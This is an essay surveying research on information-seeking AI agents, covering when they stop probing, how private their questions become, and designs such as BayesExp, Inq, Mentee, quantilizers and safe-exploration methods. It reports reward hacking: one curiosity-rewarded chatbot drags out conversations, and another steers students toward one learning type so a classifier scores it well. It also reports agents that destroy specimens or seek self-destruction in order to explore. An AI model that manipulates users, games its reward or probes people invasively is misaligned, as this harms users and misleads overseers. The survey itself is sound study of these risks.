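The price of a test often doesn't match the harm it does. In the hand-sanitiser case, the panel avoided a brain scan and an electrical recording, which are expensive but do little physical damage. Questions add nothing to the fixed price of a visit, so Dr. Stewardship has no financial reason to object to a very private one. Nori and colleagues say that a practical system would also have to consider invasiveness, risk and discomfort.

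Some designs include invasiveness separately. *GraphDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system with cost scores for tests and multipliers for their invasiveness. However, its three main performance measures are diagnostic quality, cost in dollars and number of turns, which would not show whether the multipliers spared patients invasive tests.

*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) comes closer to a pure information-gain objective. Its language models choose tests by Bayesian experimental design, the statistical method behind expected information gain. The method can handle different costs, but every test had the same cost in the experiments, so the choice depended only on expected information. The costs were equal because setting realistic ones would have required clinical experts.

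No patient could come to harm in these experiments, so the models could not learn from harm. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, a test only adds its result to the record, so a biopsy never causes bleeding and a scan never delays treatment. Nori and colleagues' benchmark also contains no healthy patients, so it can't show how often a system would investigate someone who had nothing wrong.

Real medical records solve only part of this problem. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) tests diagnostic agents on the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain. If an agent orders a test that the hospital never recorded, the test counts against it as usual, but it gets no result. The records can't show what that test would have found or done to the patient.

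### A chatbot that earns reward by working out its user

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language-model chatbot for learning what kind of person it was talking to. They assume each user belongs to one of several types, which the chatbot can't see. In theory, the chatbot would update its belief about the user's type by Bayes' rule after each reply, but in practice a separate language model, the classifier, reads the conversation after each turn and gives a probability for every type. The chatbot's reward for learning the user's type depends on those probabilities and is added to an ordinary reward for a good conversation.

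In the first of two tasks, a teacher explains a topic to a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. In the second, a fitness adviser recommends one of eight exercise plans to a simulated customer. The customer has 20 attributes, but only five affect which plan is best. A scripted adviser that asked about those attributes succeeded 88% of the time. The comparisons between rewards below come from the teaching task.

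Wan and colleagues compared several rewards. These differ, for example, when the classifier starts at even odds between two types, moves to 90% confidence in one after the first turn, and stays there.

| Reward | Classifier is right, 1 turn | Classifier is right, 10 turns | Classifier is wrong, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in accuracy | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Accuracy at each turn | 0.4 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
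| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Certainty at each turn | 0.53 bits | 5.3 bits | 5.3 bits |

"Accuracy" here is the probability the classifier assigns to the true type, minus the one half expected from guessing. "Certainty" is how far the entropy of the classifier's belief falls below its maximum. With a fifth reward, for improvement in the logarithm of accuracy, the agent is also rewarded only once for learning something.

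We can predict two problems from the table. Rewarding an agent for accuracy or certainty at every turn favours longer conversations, because the agent keeps earning reward after it has finished learning. Information gain and certainty also don't depend on which type is true, so under either measure a confident mistake earns the same reward as an equally confident correct answer.

Both problems appeared in training. Unlike chatbots rewarded for improvement in log accuracy, those rewarded for accuracy at each turn learned to prolong conversations, and more of their conversations ran past the turn limit. The extra turns were not necessarily extra questions. In a sample conversation, the accuracy-rewarded teacher asks about the student's preference in its first message and gets the answer. It then suggests one story after another about animals and books, earning a reward each turn for information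 it already has.

The certainty reward had a worse effect, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In their example, a student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies as though the student had asked for hands-on learning and proposes building experiments. Soon the student agrees that doing things is the best way to learn. Wan and colleagues suggest that the teacher was trying to get the classifier to identify the student as one particular type.

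Wan and colleagues compared the rewards by having another language model judge pairs of conversations. The table shows how often each chatbot beat one trained without a curiosity reward.

| Reward | Adapts better to story lovers | Adapts better to hands-on learners | Adapts better overall | Better conversation overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in accuracy | 94% | 56.5% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
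| Improvement in log accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% | 74% | 57.5% |
| Information gain | 66.5% | 81.5% | 74% | 33% |
| Accuracy at each turn | 66.5% | 59.5% | 63% | 40.5% |
| Certainty at each turn | 0.5% | 96% | 48.3% | 64.8% |

With the certainty reward, the chatbot almost always adapted better to hands-on learners and almost never to story lovers, as would be expected if it pushed everyone toward hands-on learning. The judge still preferred its conversations overall. The chatbot won 65.5% of the comparisons on general quality even with story lovers, whose wishes it ignored, so an ordinary check for pleasant, lively teaching would have missed the problem.

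This is a form of invasive measurement, because the chatbot changed what it was supposed to measure. A person who gives in becomes easier to classify. The information-gain chatbot adapted well overall, but it had the lowest score for general quality and did better with hands-on learners than with story lovers. Its reward also doesn't depend on the truth, although the results don't establish that this caused that imbalance.

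The accuracy-based rewards can only be calculated if someone knows the user's true type. Wan and colleagues knew it because they had created the students. A developer who trained a chatbot on conversations with strangers usually wouldn't know it, but could still calculate information gain or certainty. So the rewards that are easiest to use with real people don't measure whether the chatbot has understood them.

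The teaching task can't show whether a curious chatbot would escalate to more intrusive questions, because the most informative question is also one of the mildest. There is at most one bit to learn, and the student will usually reveal it if asked.

### Choosing questions by information gain

Other systems calculate the expected information gain of each question before asking it. When a request is unclear, *CLAIM* (2026) generates several clarifying questions, simulates the user's answer to each, and has several language models respond to the request with and without that answer. It chooses the question that most reduces the entropy of their responses. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares choosing questions by expected information gain with asking about whichever preference is most uncertain. The two rules can choose different questions, because a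 preference can be hard to guess and still reveal nothing about a person's other preferences.

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, measured how soon this kind of questioning runs out of useful questions. Their system chooses from World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion, politics and ethics. At each step, it asks the question whose answer it estimates would reveal the most about the person's other answers. It stops when the estimate for the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the estimate for the first. Xu and colleagues tested the system on the recorded answers of 848 people in the US and the UK, letting it ask at most ten of 131 questions.

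One well-chosen question gave 43.5% of the improvement in prediction that a person's full set of answers would have given, and two gave 70.1%. The system stopped after 8.1 questions on average, by which point it had achieved 93.5% of that improvement. Always asking ten questions brought no significant further gain.

The definition of the target mattered a great deal. Xu and colleagues compared their system with a standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale and stops once it has measured that position precisely. The standard test stopped sooner, after 6.7 questions, but achieved only 31.2% of the benefit. It had measured one trait precisely, but that trait probably did little to predict most of the other answers. On a second survey, the standard test never reached its required precision and used almost all of its ten questions.

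Whether Xu and colleagues' system stops also depends on which questions are on its list. If somebody added a more revealing question, that question could score above the threshold, and the system would ask it.

### When other models stop

Most language models don't explicitly calculate what they still have to learn, and they stop in a less orderly way. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a small model trained for diagnosis often finished after one step, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 more often took three. Stopping early is efficient if the first result settles the question but dangerous if it doesn't. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) distinguishes these cases in psychiatry by comparing when a model commits to a diagnosis with the earliest point at which psychiatrists judged the information sufficient.

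*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that models were more likely to stop seeking information too early on tasks where more of it was missing. An information seeker should be less likely to stop early on those tasks, because it has more to gain from continuing.

Other systems keep querying when there is nothing to gain. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents with search tools kept querying sources they had judged useless. Telling them they had a limited number of steps made them stop at the limit, regardless of the evidence. Telling one model that it could answer without evidence made it stop too early. When a source failed three times and then recovered, that model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

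These errors match neither of the simple predictions for an information seeker, which are that it will stop when it has little left to learn or move to a stronger probe when a weaker one stops yielding information. *CaRT* (2025) treats knowing when to stop as a skill that language models need to learn separately from choosing good questions. Better training may make models behave more like the ideal agents. That would remove wasted queries but also give the models more reason to use whichever probe is still informative.

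### How private do the questions become?

Information gain has no term for privacy or harm. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter. A question about the candidate's health could also provide one bit, and it would then score the same as the other two.

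De Lima and Yang then asked 11 language models which pieces of information were worth pursuing for various purposes. The models agreed only moderately, with most pairwise correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. A developer who leaves this judgment to a language model is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which parts of a person's life the system will investigate.

A system that asks fewer questions can still learn as much private information, because it can infer something sensitive about a person by asking about something else. Xu and colleagues' system also adjusts a language model to answer as a particular person would, and these adjustments differed between people mainly in religious traditionalism. A person's position on this scale correlated at 0.49 with their score for loyalty, authority and purity on a moral questionnaire that the system had never seen.

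What an agent is rewarded for learning can limit its questioning. In the exercise task of Wan and colleagues, finding out which of eight plans fits a customer yields at most three bits of information. The scripted adviser asks between two and five questions and stops once it knows which plan fits. It asks some customers whether they are comfortable with their finances, because that affects the recommendation. Religion and political views don't affect it, so a reward for identifying the best plan gives the adviser little reason to ask about them. A reward for learning a customer's whole profile would give it a reason to ask those questions too, and to continue long after it knew which plan to recommend.

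People may well answer a chatbot's questions about private matters. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) found that chatbots designed to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about a user could also have an incentive to seek personal information, without anyone intending it, if the most informative facts left to learn were private.

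## Can an information seeker be built to stop at enough?

A designer can make an information seeker stop, but most available designs limit how much the agent learns and don't restrict which probes it uses. The earlier specimen example is a useful test of these designs. In that example, the records hold 2 bits, the interview adds 1 more, and the destructive scan gives all 4.

### Exploring only when there is enough to learn

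*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes BayesExp, an agent that normally pursues a task reward but explores when it expects to learn enough from doing so. At each step, the agent calculates the largest expected information gain any plan could achieve within its planning horizon. If that gain exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative plan to the end of the horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step toward its task reward and checks again.

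The threshold shrinks toward zero over time because an agent that stops exploring altogether can get stuck. Laurent Orseau proved that a Bayesian agent that seeks only reward eventually treats its current strategy as good enough, and called this the "good enough effect". If the world later changes so that another action gives more reward, the agent never finds out, and in his proof it loses half of the maximum reward from then on. BayesExp keeps exploring, at longer and longer intervals. Its average shortfall from the best possible performance goes to zero, as long as the threshold shrinks slowly enough for the length of its plans.

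*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) attributes the growing gaps between bursts to finite starting entropy, which limits how much the agent can learn. A fixed threshold would therefore also limit the expected number of bursts, but a threshold that shrinks to zero does not. If a probe's expected gain stays the same, however small it is, the threshold eventually drops below it.

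Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a specimen has a hidden defect, which it could detect only by cutting the specimen open. The expected information gain from cutting is 0.011 bits. If the threshold is $1/\sqrt t$ bits at step $t$, it falls below 0.011 bits after about 7,700 steps, and the agent cuts the specimen open once no other plan is more informative. A penalty in the task reward would not prevent this, because BayesExp ignores the task reward while it explores.

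A fixed threshold of 0.05 bits would rule out this probe on its own, but the agent would lose its performance guarantee. The threshold also applies to whole plans, so a plan to cut open five such specimens, with a total expected gain of 0.057 bits, would still pass. Any threshold low enough to let the agent read the records would also let it scan, since the scan is more informative.

Inq, the agent whose exploration fades because its starting entropy is finite, uses a probability instead of a threshold. Cohen and colleagues have it consider the most informative plan of each length. At each step, its chance of following a plan of $m$ steps is

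$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that they set to 1 in their experiments. The cap is 1/2 for a one-step plan and 1/36 for each step of a three-step plan. Inq draws again at every step, so it rarely completes a long plan.

Inq has a stronger guarantee than BayesExp. Its performance, not just its average over its lifetime, approaches the best possible in any computable world, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted. No deterministic agent can achieve this. A randomized agent can let its chance of exploring fall to zero and still never stop exploring. For example, if it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion.

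Inq can still use harmful probes under this rule. If the most informative one-step plan left is a harmful probe that offers a hundredth of a bit, Inq has a 1% chance of using it at each step and a better than even chance of using it within 69 steps. In the specimen example, once Inq has the results of the records and the interview, the scan still offers one bit, which is enough to raise the chance of scanning at each step to the cap of one half. Inq therefore destroys the specimen with the scan in two steps on average.

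In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent has a guarantee like Inq's, and the world never offers it near-maximal reward forever, any event will either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. They had the agent's own destruction in mind, but the theorem also covers the destruction of the last specimen. Their alternative agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor.

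### Bonuses that cancel out

Another approach is to reward the agent for learning and later take the reward back. Let $\Phi(b)$ be a score for the agent's beliefs $b$, such as the number of bits it knows about a target. A potential-based reward adds this bonus at each step:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1})-\Phi(b_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. When we add up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps, all the scores in between cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(b_T)-\Phi(b_0)$. The starting score $\Phi(b_0)$ is the same for every plan. The other term shrinks to zero over an unlimited future if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the score has a limit. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every plan and can't change which is best.

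The table shows the bonuses for the specimen example with $\gamma=0.9$.

| Plan | Bonus at the first step | Bonus at every later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the records and stop | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Scan | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for plain information gain would receive 4 for scanning and 2 for reading the records. The agent here receives the bonus when it learns, then loses it again through deductions that continue for as long as it holds the knowledge.

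A bonus that cancels out can still help an agent learning by trial and error, because it arrives early. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a result that applies to simple learners, which store their estimates in a table. For them, the bonus works like a different set of starting estimates, so it influences what the agent tries first.

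*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory to scores that depend on everything an agent has observed. In one experiment, an agent had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward. A bonus based on the number of different levers tried so far made the agent try more of them, and it still settled on the rewarding lever. With a bonus for varied recent choices, which does not cancel, the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

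They also tested Mountain Car, the task of rocking an underpowered car out of a valley. When they rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting rewards. A potential-based bonus for the greatest distance reached so far helped it get to the goal sooner.

The cancellation depends on what happens to the score at the end. Without discounting, the final score doesn't fade, so the total bonus is the agent's final certainty minus its initial certainty, which is the information it has gained. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the usual information-gain reward has this form. It is a potential-based reward that is never cancelled. In tasks that end, designers usually restore the cancellation by setting the score to zero at the last step. Lidayan and colleagues object that knowledge doesn't lose its value when an episode ends.

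They offer a different condition, that the score has a limit and never falls during training. Such a score eventually has almost no room to rise. From then on, the policy that earns the most with the bonus is nearly as good at the task as the best policy without it. An agent's certainty can fall after a surprising result, so to meet this condition strictly, a designer could use the highest certainty the agent has reached so far as the score.

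This theorem describes the agent's behaviour late in training. Earlier, while the score can still rise, the agent may destroy specimens to raise it. Once the score can no longer rise, only the task reward matters, so the agent will scan if the task requires the fourth bit. Without a task, all plans have equal value and the agent has no reason to spare the specimen.

Wan and colleagues cite the cancellation theorem for the chatbot that learned about its user, but they calculated its bonuses without the discount factor, so the chatbot still earns a net reward for working out who it is talking to.

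### Deciding how much to learn

A designer can also give the agent less to learn. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy developed this idea for agents that look for a good enough action when finding the best one would take too long. They use rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that calculates how few bits are needed for a description with a limited amount of error:

$$R(D)=\min_{p(\chi\mid\theta)\,:\ \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(\theta,\chi)]\,\le\, D} I(\theta;\chi).$$

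Here $\theta$ is the full truth, $\chi$ is a simpler learning target (such as a good-enough action), and $D$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate. The formula finds the target that requires the least information about $\theta$. An agent that seeks information about $\chi$ instead of $\theta$ can expect to gain at most $R(D)$ bits in total.

Suppose there are 1,000 treatments and nobody knows how they rank. Finding the best one takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. If any of the top 100 will do, finding one takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

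Suppose the agent in the specimen example has to name the trait and is allowed to be wrong in a proportion $D$ of cases. Then $R(D)=4-h(D)-D\log_2 15$, where $h(D)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $D$. The last column of the table shows how many specimens the agent must scan to be that accurate, if it first uses the records and the interview on each one.

| Errors allowed | Minimum information | Specimens scanned |
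|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 bits | 100% |
| 1% | 3.88 bits | 98% |
| 10% | 3.14 bits | 80% |
| 25% | 2.21 bits | 50% |
| 50% | 1.05 bits | 0% |

The formula assumes that the agent can choose the most useful bits, but real probes don't allow that choice. The records and the interview yield 3 bits but leave two possible values, so the agent is right only half the time without a scan. Tolerating a 10% error rate cuts the required information by more than a fifth, but the agent still loses four specimens in five to the scan.

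Dilip Arumugam and Van Roy let the agent choose its own target and revise it as it learns. It minimises

$$I(\theta;\chi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(\theta,\chi)],$$

where $\beta$ sets how many bits it is worth seeking to avoid one unit of loss. When the stakes are high, the second term dominates and the target becomes almost the full truth. An agent choosing a treatment for 100 million people would have little reason to settle for an approximate answer.

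A modest target can make the agent stop, but it doesn't make the agent choose less invasive measurements. If the agent needs only the two bits in the records, it may still run the scan, since the scan provides them just as well.

### Settling for a good enough plan

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that minimising a quantity that can't go below zero suggests a definite end, while maximising suggests an open-ended pursuit. A satisficer also has a definite end, because it accepts any plan whose expected result reaches a fixed target.

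The main objection is that a target for how much an agent learns doesn't restrict how it learns. If the target is 3 bits, the agent can meet it by reading the records and holding the interview, or by running the scan, which exceeds it in one step. A satisficer that prefers to finish sooner will run the scan and destroy the specimen, while one with no preference might choose either method.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016. The designer gives a quantilizer a base distribution, such as the plans human researchers might use. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected result, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random, in proportion to its base probability. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm rises by at most the same factor.

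Suppose 60% of researchers would only read the records, 39% would also hold the interview, and 1% would scan.

| Plans kept | Chance of scanning | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1% | 2.41 bits |
| Best 50% | 2% | 2.82 bits |
| Best 10% | 10% | 3.10 bits |
| Best 1% | 100% | 4 bits |

The scan is the most informative plan, so its probability rises by the full factor of $1/q$ for each value of $q$. Narrowing the choice from the best 50% of plans to the best 10% adds 0.28 bits per specimen and destroys five times as many specimens. The method protects best against harmful plans that are absent from the base distribution, because their probability stays at zero. It protects less when researchers already use the harmful probe occasionally.

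Aspiration-based agents aim to meet a target exactly, rather than meet or exceed it. Under a target of exactly 3 bits, the agent can't simply choose the scan, because it is too informative. But if the target applies to the expected gain, the agent can scan with probability 3/4 and otherwise do nothing, which also averages 3 bits. Many plans can meet the same target, so in designs by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, the designer can add a separate safety criterion to choose among them.

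An information seeker needs a criterion for stopping, and the simplest is to choose the least invasive plan that reaches a target amount of information. With a target of 3 bits, the agent reads the records, holds the interview and stops. The designer has to rank the probes by invasiveness.

This rule is sensitive to the target. If the designer raises the target from 3 bits to 3.1, the least invasive way to meet it is to scan every specimen if the target applies to each one, or one in ten if it applies on average. A designer who doesn't know in advance how much the mild probes can reveal could easily set the target slightly too high. The agent therefore also needs a limit on invasiveness that holds even when it misses its target. The causal-discovery procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues has both a preference for mild experiments and a preset limit.

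### Is the agent ever sure that it has enough?

Critics of satisficing worry that an agent will keep gathering data to make sure it has reached its target. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. It can never be certain that it has made enough, so it keeps checking.

This wish for certainty could lead an information seeker to escalate. In the earlier yes-or-no question, independent interviews are 90% accurate and a destructive scan is always right. The agent is 90% sure after one interview, 98.8% sure after two that agree, and 99.9% sure after three. Interviews alone never bring it to 100%, so an agent that maximises its chance of being right scans immediately.

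The designer can set a level of confidence that counts as enough. If the agent needs to be 95% sure, it can stop as soon as one answer has two more interviews in its favor than the other. This takes 2.4 interviews on average and no scan. However, the agent must treat 95% and 100% as equally good, and it must prefer stopping when plans are tied. Without that preference, a satisficer could go on collecting data, since continuing is also acceptable.

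Another reply is that an information target is about the agent's own beliefs. The paperclip maker has to inspect the world to count its paperclips, but an information seeker can calculate the entropy of its beliefs without taking another measurement. After the records and the interview, it can work out that exactly 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

This works only if the agent trusts its model. If it suspects that the records are forged or that its memory is faulty, those possibilities become further hypotheses, and it has more to learn before it reaches the same certainty. Mild probes may not resolve the doubt. A small penalty for each probe can help by ending repeated checks.

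The form of the target matters most when the thing being measured keeps changing, because an agent can then reach a target for total information gain and stop, but must keep measuring to maintain a given level of certainty. Suppose an agent has to keep the variance of its estimate of a person's stress level below 3, where drift adds 1 to the variance each day and the sensor noise has a variance of 1. Each reading lowers the variance from 3 to 0.75, and after two and a quarter days it is back at 3. The agent will therefore go on measuring that person for as long as it runs, even though its goal has a limit.

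### Do trained systems respect a limit?

All these designs assume that the agent does what its objective recommends, but a trained agent may not. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the task reward, each agent earned a reward for relieving three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. This second reward cancels in much the same way as a potential-based bonus, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from it in an episode.

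Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. An ideal agent would use it once or twice and still solve the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that the highest-earning plan solved the task on every one. The trained agents did far worse.

| Task | Solved without the reset action | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 runs | 2 of 80 runs |
| Key, door and ball | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

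The agents with the reset action kept acting almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success on the first task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 the agents solved it in only 3 of 20 runs. Metoyer tested one learning algorithm and a reward that was only partly about novelty, so the numbers may not apply to information seekers. But the result shows that capping a reward doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will take the small amount available and move on.

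Language models can also fail to respect limits that they appear to understand. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple text-based tasks lasting 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In one task, the model had to keep a level near a target by choosing how much to add at each step, while random changes pushed the level up or down. The model earned a point for every unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of that distance. At 11 units too high, it lost 110 points per step, so overshooting was never worthwhile.

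The models succeeded throughout some runs, but in many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began making errors. Some kept increasing a quantity far beyond its target, some neglected one of two objectives, and some began repeating their earlier actions. They had the full history of their actions and rewards, which came nowhere near filling their context windows. Not all the errors were excesses. When GPT-4o mini managed a renewable resource, it let the stock grow to its maximum and then harvested too little.

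Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns partly by reading the logs, and tested two small models that are now far behind the best. None of the tasks had a target for information. The models could wait and do nothing when they had one level to maintain, but had trouble doing so when they had two. This is still relevant to an information seeker, because an agent told to learn enough and do little harm also has two objectives, and has to do nothing once it has learned enough.

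## Can exploration be limited to safe means?

A designer can limit an agent's exploration to safe means, but someone has to decide which means are safe, and the agent has to leave some questions unanswered. The agent also loses any guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible in every world. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about its world, an agent with this guarantee will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

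### An agent that has to try everything

The guarantee has a strong and a weak form. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time. Suppose one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A strongly optimal agent's chance of pulling the worse lever goes to zero, while a weakly optimal agent can keep pulling it at longer and longer intervals. Inq, from the previous section, has the strong guarantee, and BayesExp has the weak one.

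The assumption, called No Heaven, is that nothing the agent can do in the real world leads to near-maximal reward forever. The agent may receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but not at almost every step. Without this assumption, an agent might reach a state that nothing could improve on, and it could then safely stop exploring.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a strongly optimal agent scans specimens a thousand times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second world is identical to the real one until the 1,001st scan, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent never makes that scan, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, one more scan would always bring maximum reward from then on, so the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one never shrinks to zero. This contradicts strong optimality, so the agent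 has to scan again. The same argument applies after any number of scans.

Cohen and colleagues call this result the "Try Everything" lemma. It applies to any computable plan started from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving an unlimited number is zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it loses access to the means of destroying itself, so that no recurring situation offers even a small fixed chance of it. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world, because an agent that cannot destroy itself by any means has lost much of its ability to act.

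### What the theorem means for invasive probes

The theorem covers any event, so an agent with the strong guarantee will also dissect a living subject unless it loses the chance to do so. Locking away the instruments is not enough to prevent this if the agent keeps getting a small chance to break the lock.

However, the theorem is about agents that seek reward and must rule out every possible better policy. Such an agent makes its 1,001st scan to meet that requirement, even if it expects to learn little. If it gives the second world a probability of one in a million, the scan has an expected gain of about 0.00002 bits. Expected gains shrink as the agent learns, but the guarantee still requires it to keep trying everything. The theorem also doesn't limit the time between attempts, which could be longer than a human lifetime.

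The theorem does not cover agents that lack the guarantee, so one could object that designers should build a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises its expected reward given its beliefs and explores only when that seems worth the risk. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, such an agent chooses between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either never gives a reward or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second button never gives a reward and 1/4 that it does so from the start, and the reward at each step counts for 10% less than at the step before.

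| | Value of trying the second button | Value of staying with the first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | at least 0.588 | 0.5 |
| After a failure at step 100 | at most 0.455 | 0.5 |

The agent should try the second button early on, but once the button has failed at step 100, trying again is no longer worth the lost reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, even though the agent may miss a button that would have given reward forever. An agent that sought only information would press the button again, because doing so at the next step still has an expected information gain of 0.0014 bits.

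Cohen replies that Bayes-optimality guarantees very little. How much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its starting beliefs, and almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of starting beliefs. Such an agent balances learning against staying safe, but nothing ensures that it does so correctly. Cohen would therefore still have people guide the agent toward situations where learning and safety conflict less.

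Another objection is that the guarantee covers absurd worlds that a sensible agent can ignore, such as ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Cohen accepts that we can be fairly sure about physics, but argues that more realistic uncertainty still forces an agent to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. Designers can assume that every mistake is recoverable, give the agent some knowledge in advance, or let it ask for help.

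### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues chose help. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward most of the time, but at some steps it lets a mentor choose the action. The probability that it does so is

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{g_m}{m(m+1)}.$$

Here $g_m$ is a score between 0 and 1 for following the mentor for $m$ steps. To compute it, Mentee takes the information it expects to gain per step, multiplies it by a constant $\eta$ and caps the result at 1. It then averages this with the values from the previous $m-1$ steps. The weights $1/(m(m+1))$ sum to 1, so $\beta$ is a valid probability. Mentee asks for help more often when it expects to learn more, either about the world or about how the mentor behaves.

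Mentee explores by asking its mentor for help, and as with Inq, its probability of exploring goes to zero because its starting entropy is finite. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but people have to trust it to avoid whatever harm they are worried about.

The experiment used a grid of 100 cells, each with a one in five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. It knew where all the traps were, which a human mentor rarely will. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor. It also got more than Inq, BayesExp and a third asymptotically optimal agent, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7% of steps.

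In the specimen example, suppose the mentor reads the records and holds the interview but never scans. Once Mentee has learned the mentor's habits and the 3 bits from the records and interview, it gains nothing more by asking, so it stops exploring with 1 bit of uncertainty left. Inq would have scanned. But Mentee has no rule against scanning. If its task rewards naming the trait and it predicts that a scan would reveal the trait, it will scan to get the reward. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly.

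They also consider letting the mentor veto dangerous actions, which they think is better if the mentor can recognise the danger in time. They worry that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. A mentor who would never have thought of a forty-step procedure that kills a colony of animals might approve each of its steps.

Plaut and colleagues strengthen the guarantee. Their agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell no longer counts as a success. Both the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking for help go to zero.

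The main assumption is that what the mentor taught the agent in one situation carries over to similar ones. The guarantee also takes effect slowly when situations vary in many ways. If they vary along $n$ dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

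### Exploring inside a safe set

Other designers give the agent some knowledge in advance and let it explore by itself within limits. An agent can be unsure what an interview will reveal and still be confident that the interview will do no harm. Bottero, Luis and colleagues apply this idea in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022). Their method tests the most informative setting among those that are safe with high probability. They prove that with high probability the method never breaks the safety constraint, and that it learns about the constraint to any desired precision. Their *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) extends the method to finding the best safe setting.

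As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, apply the same idea to agents that plan over many steps. The agent doesn't know how the world responds to its actions, so it keeps a set of models that fit the data. In each episode it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_t \sigma(s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f}\,J_c(\pi,f)\le d.$$

The first part sends the agent where its model is most uncertain, as measured by $\sigma$, a stand-in for information gain. The second part requires the expected total cost $J_c$ to stay below a limit $d$ under every plausible model $f$.

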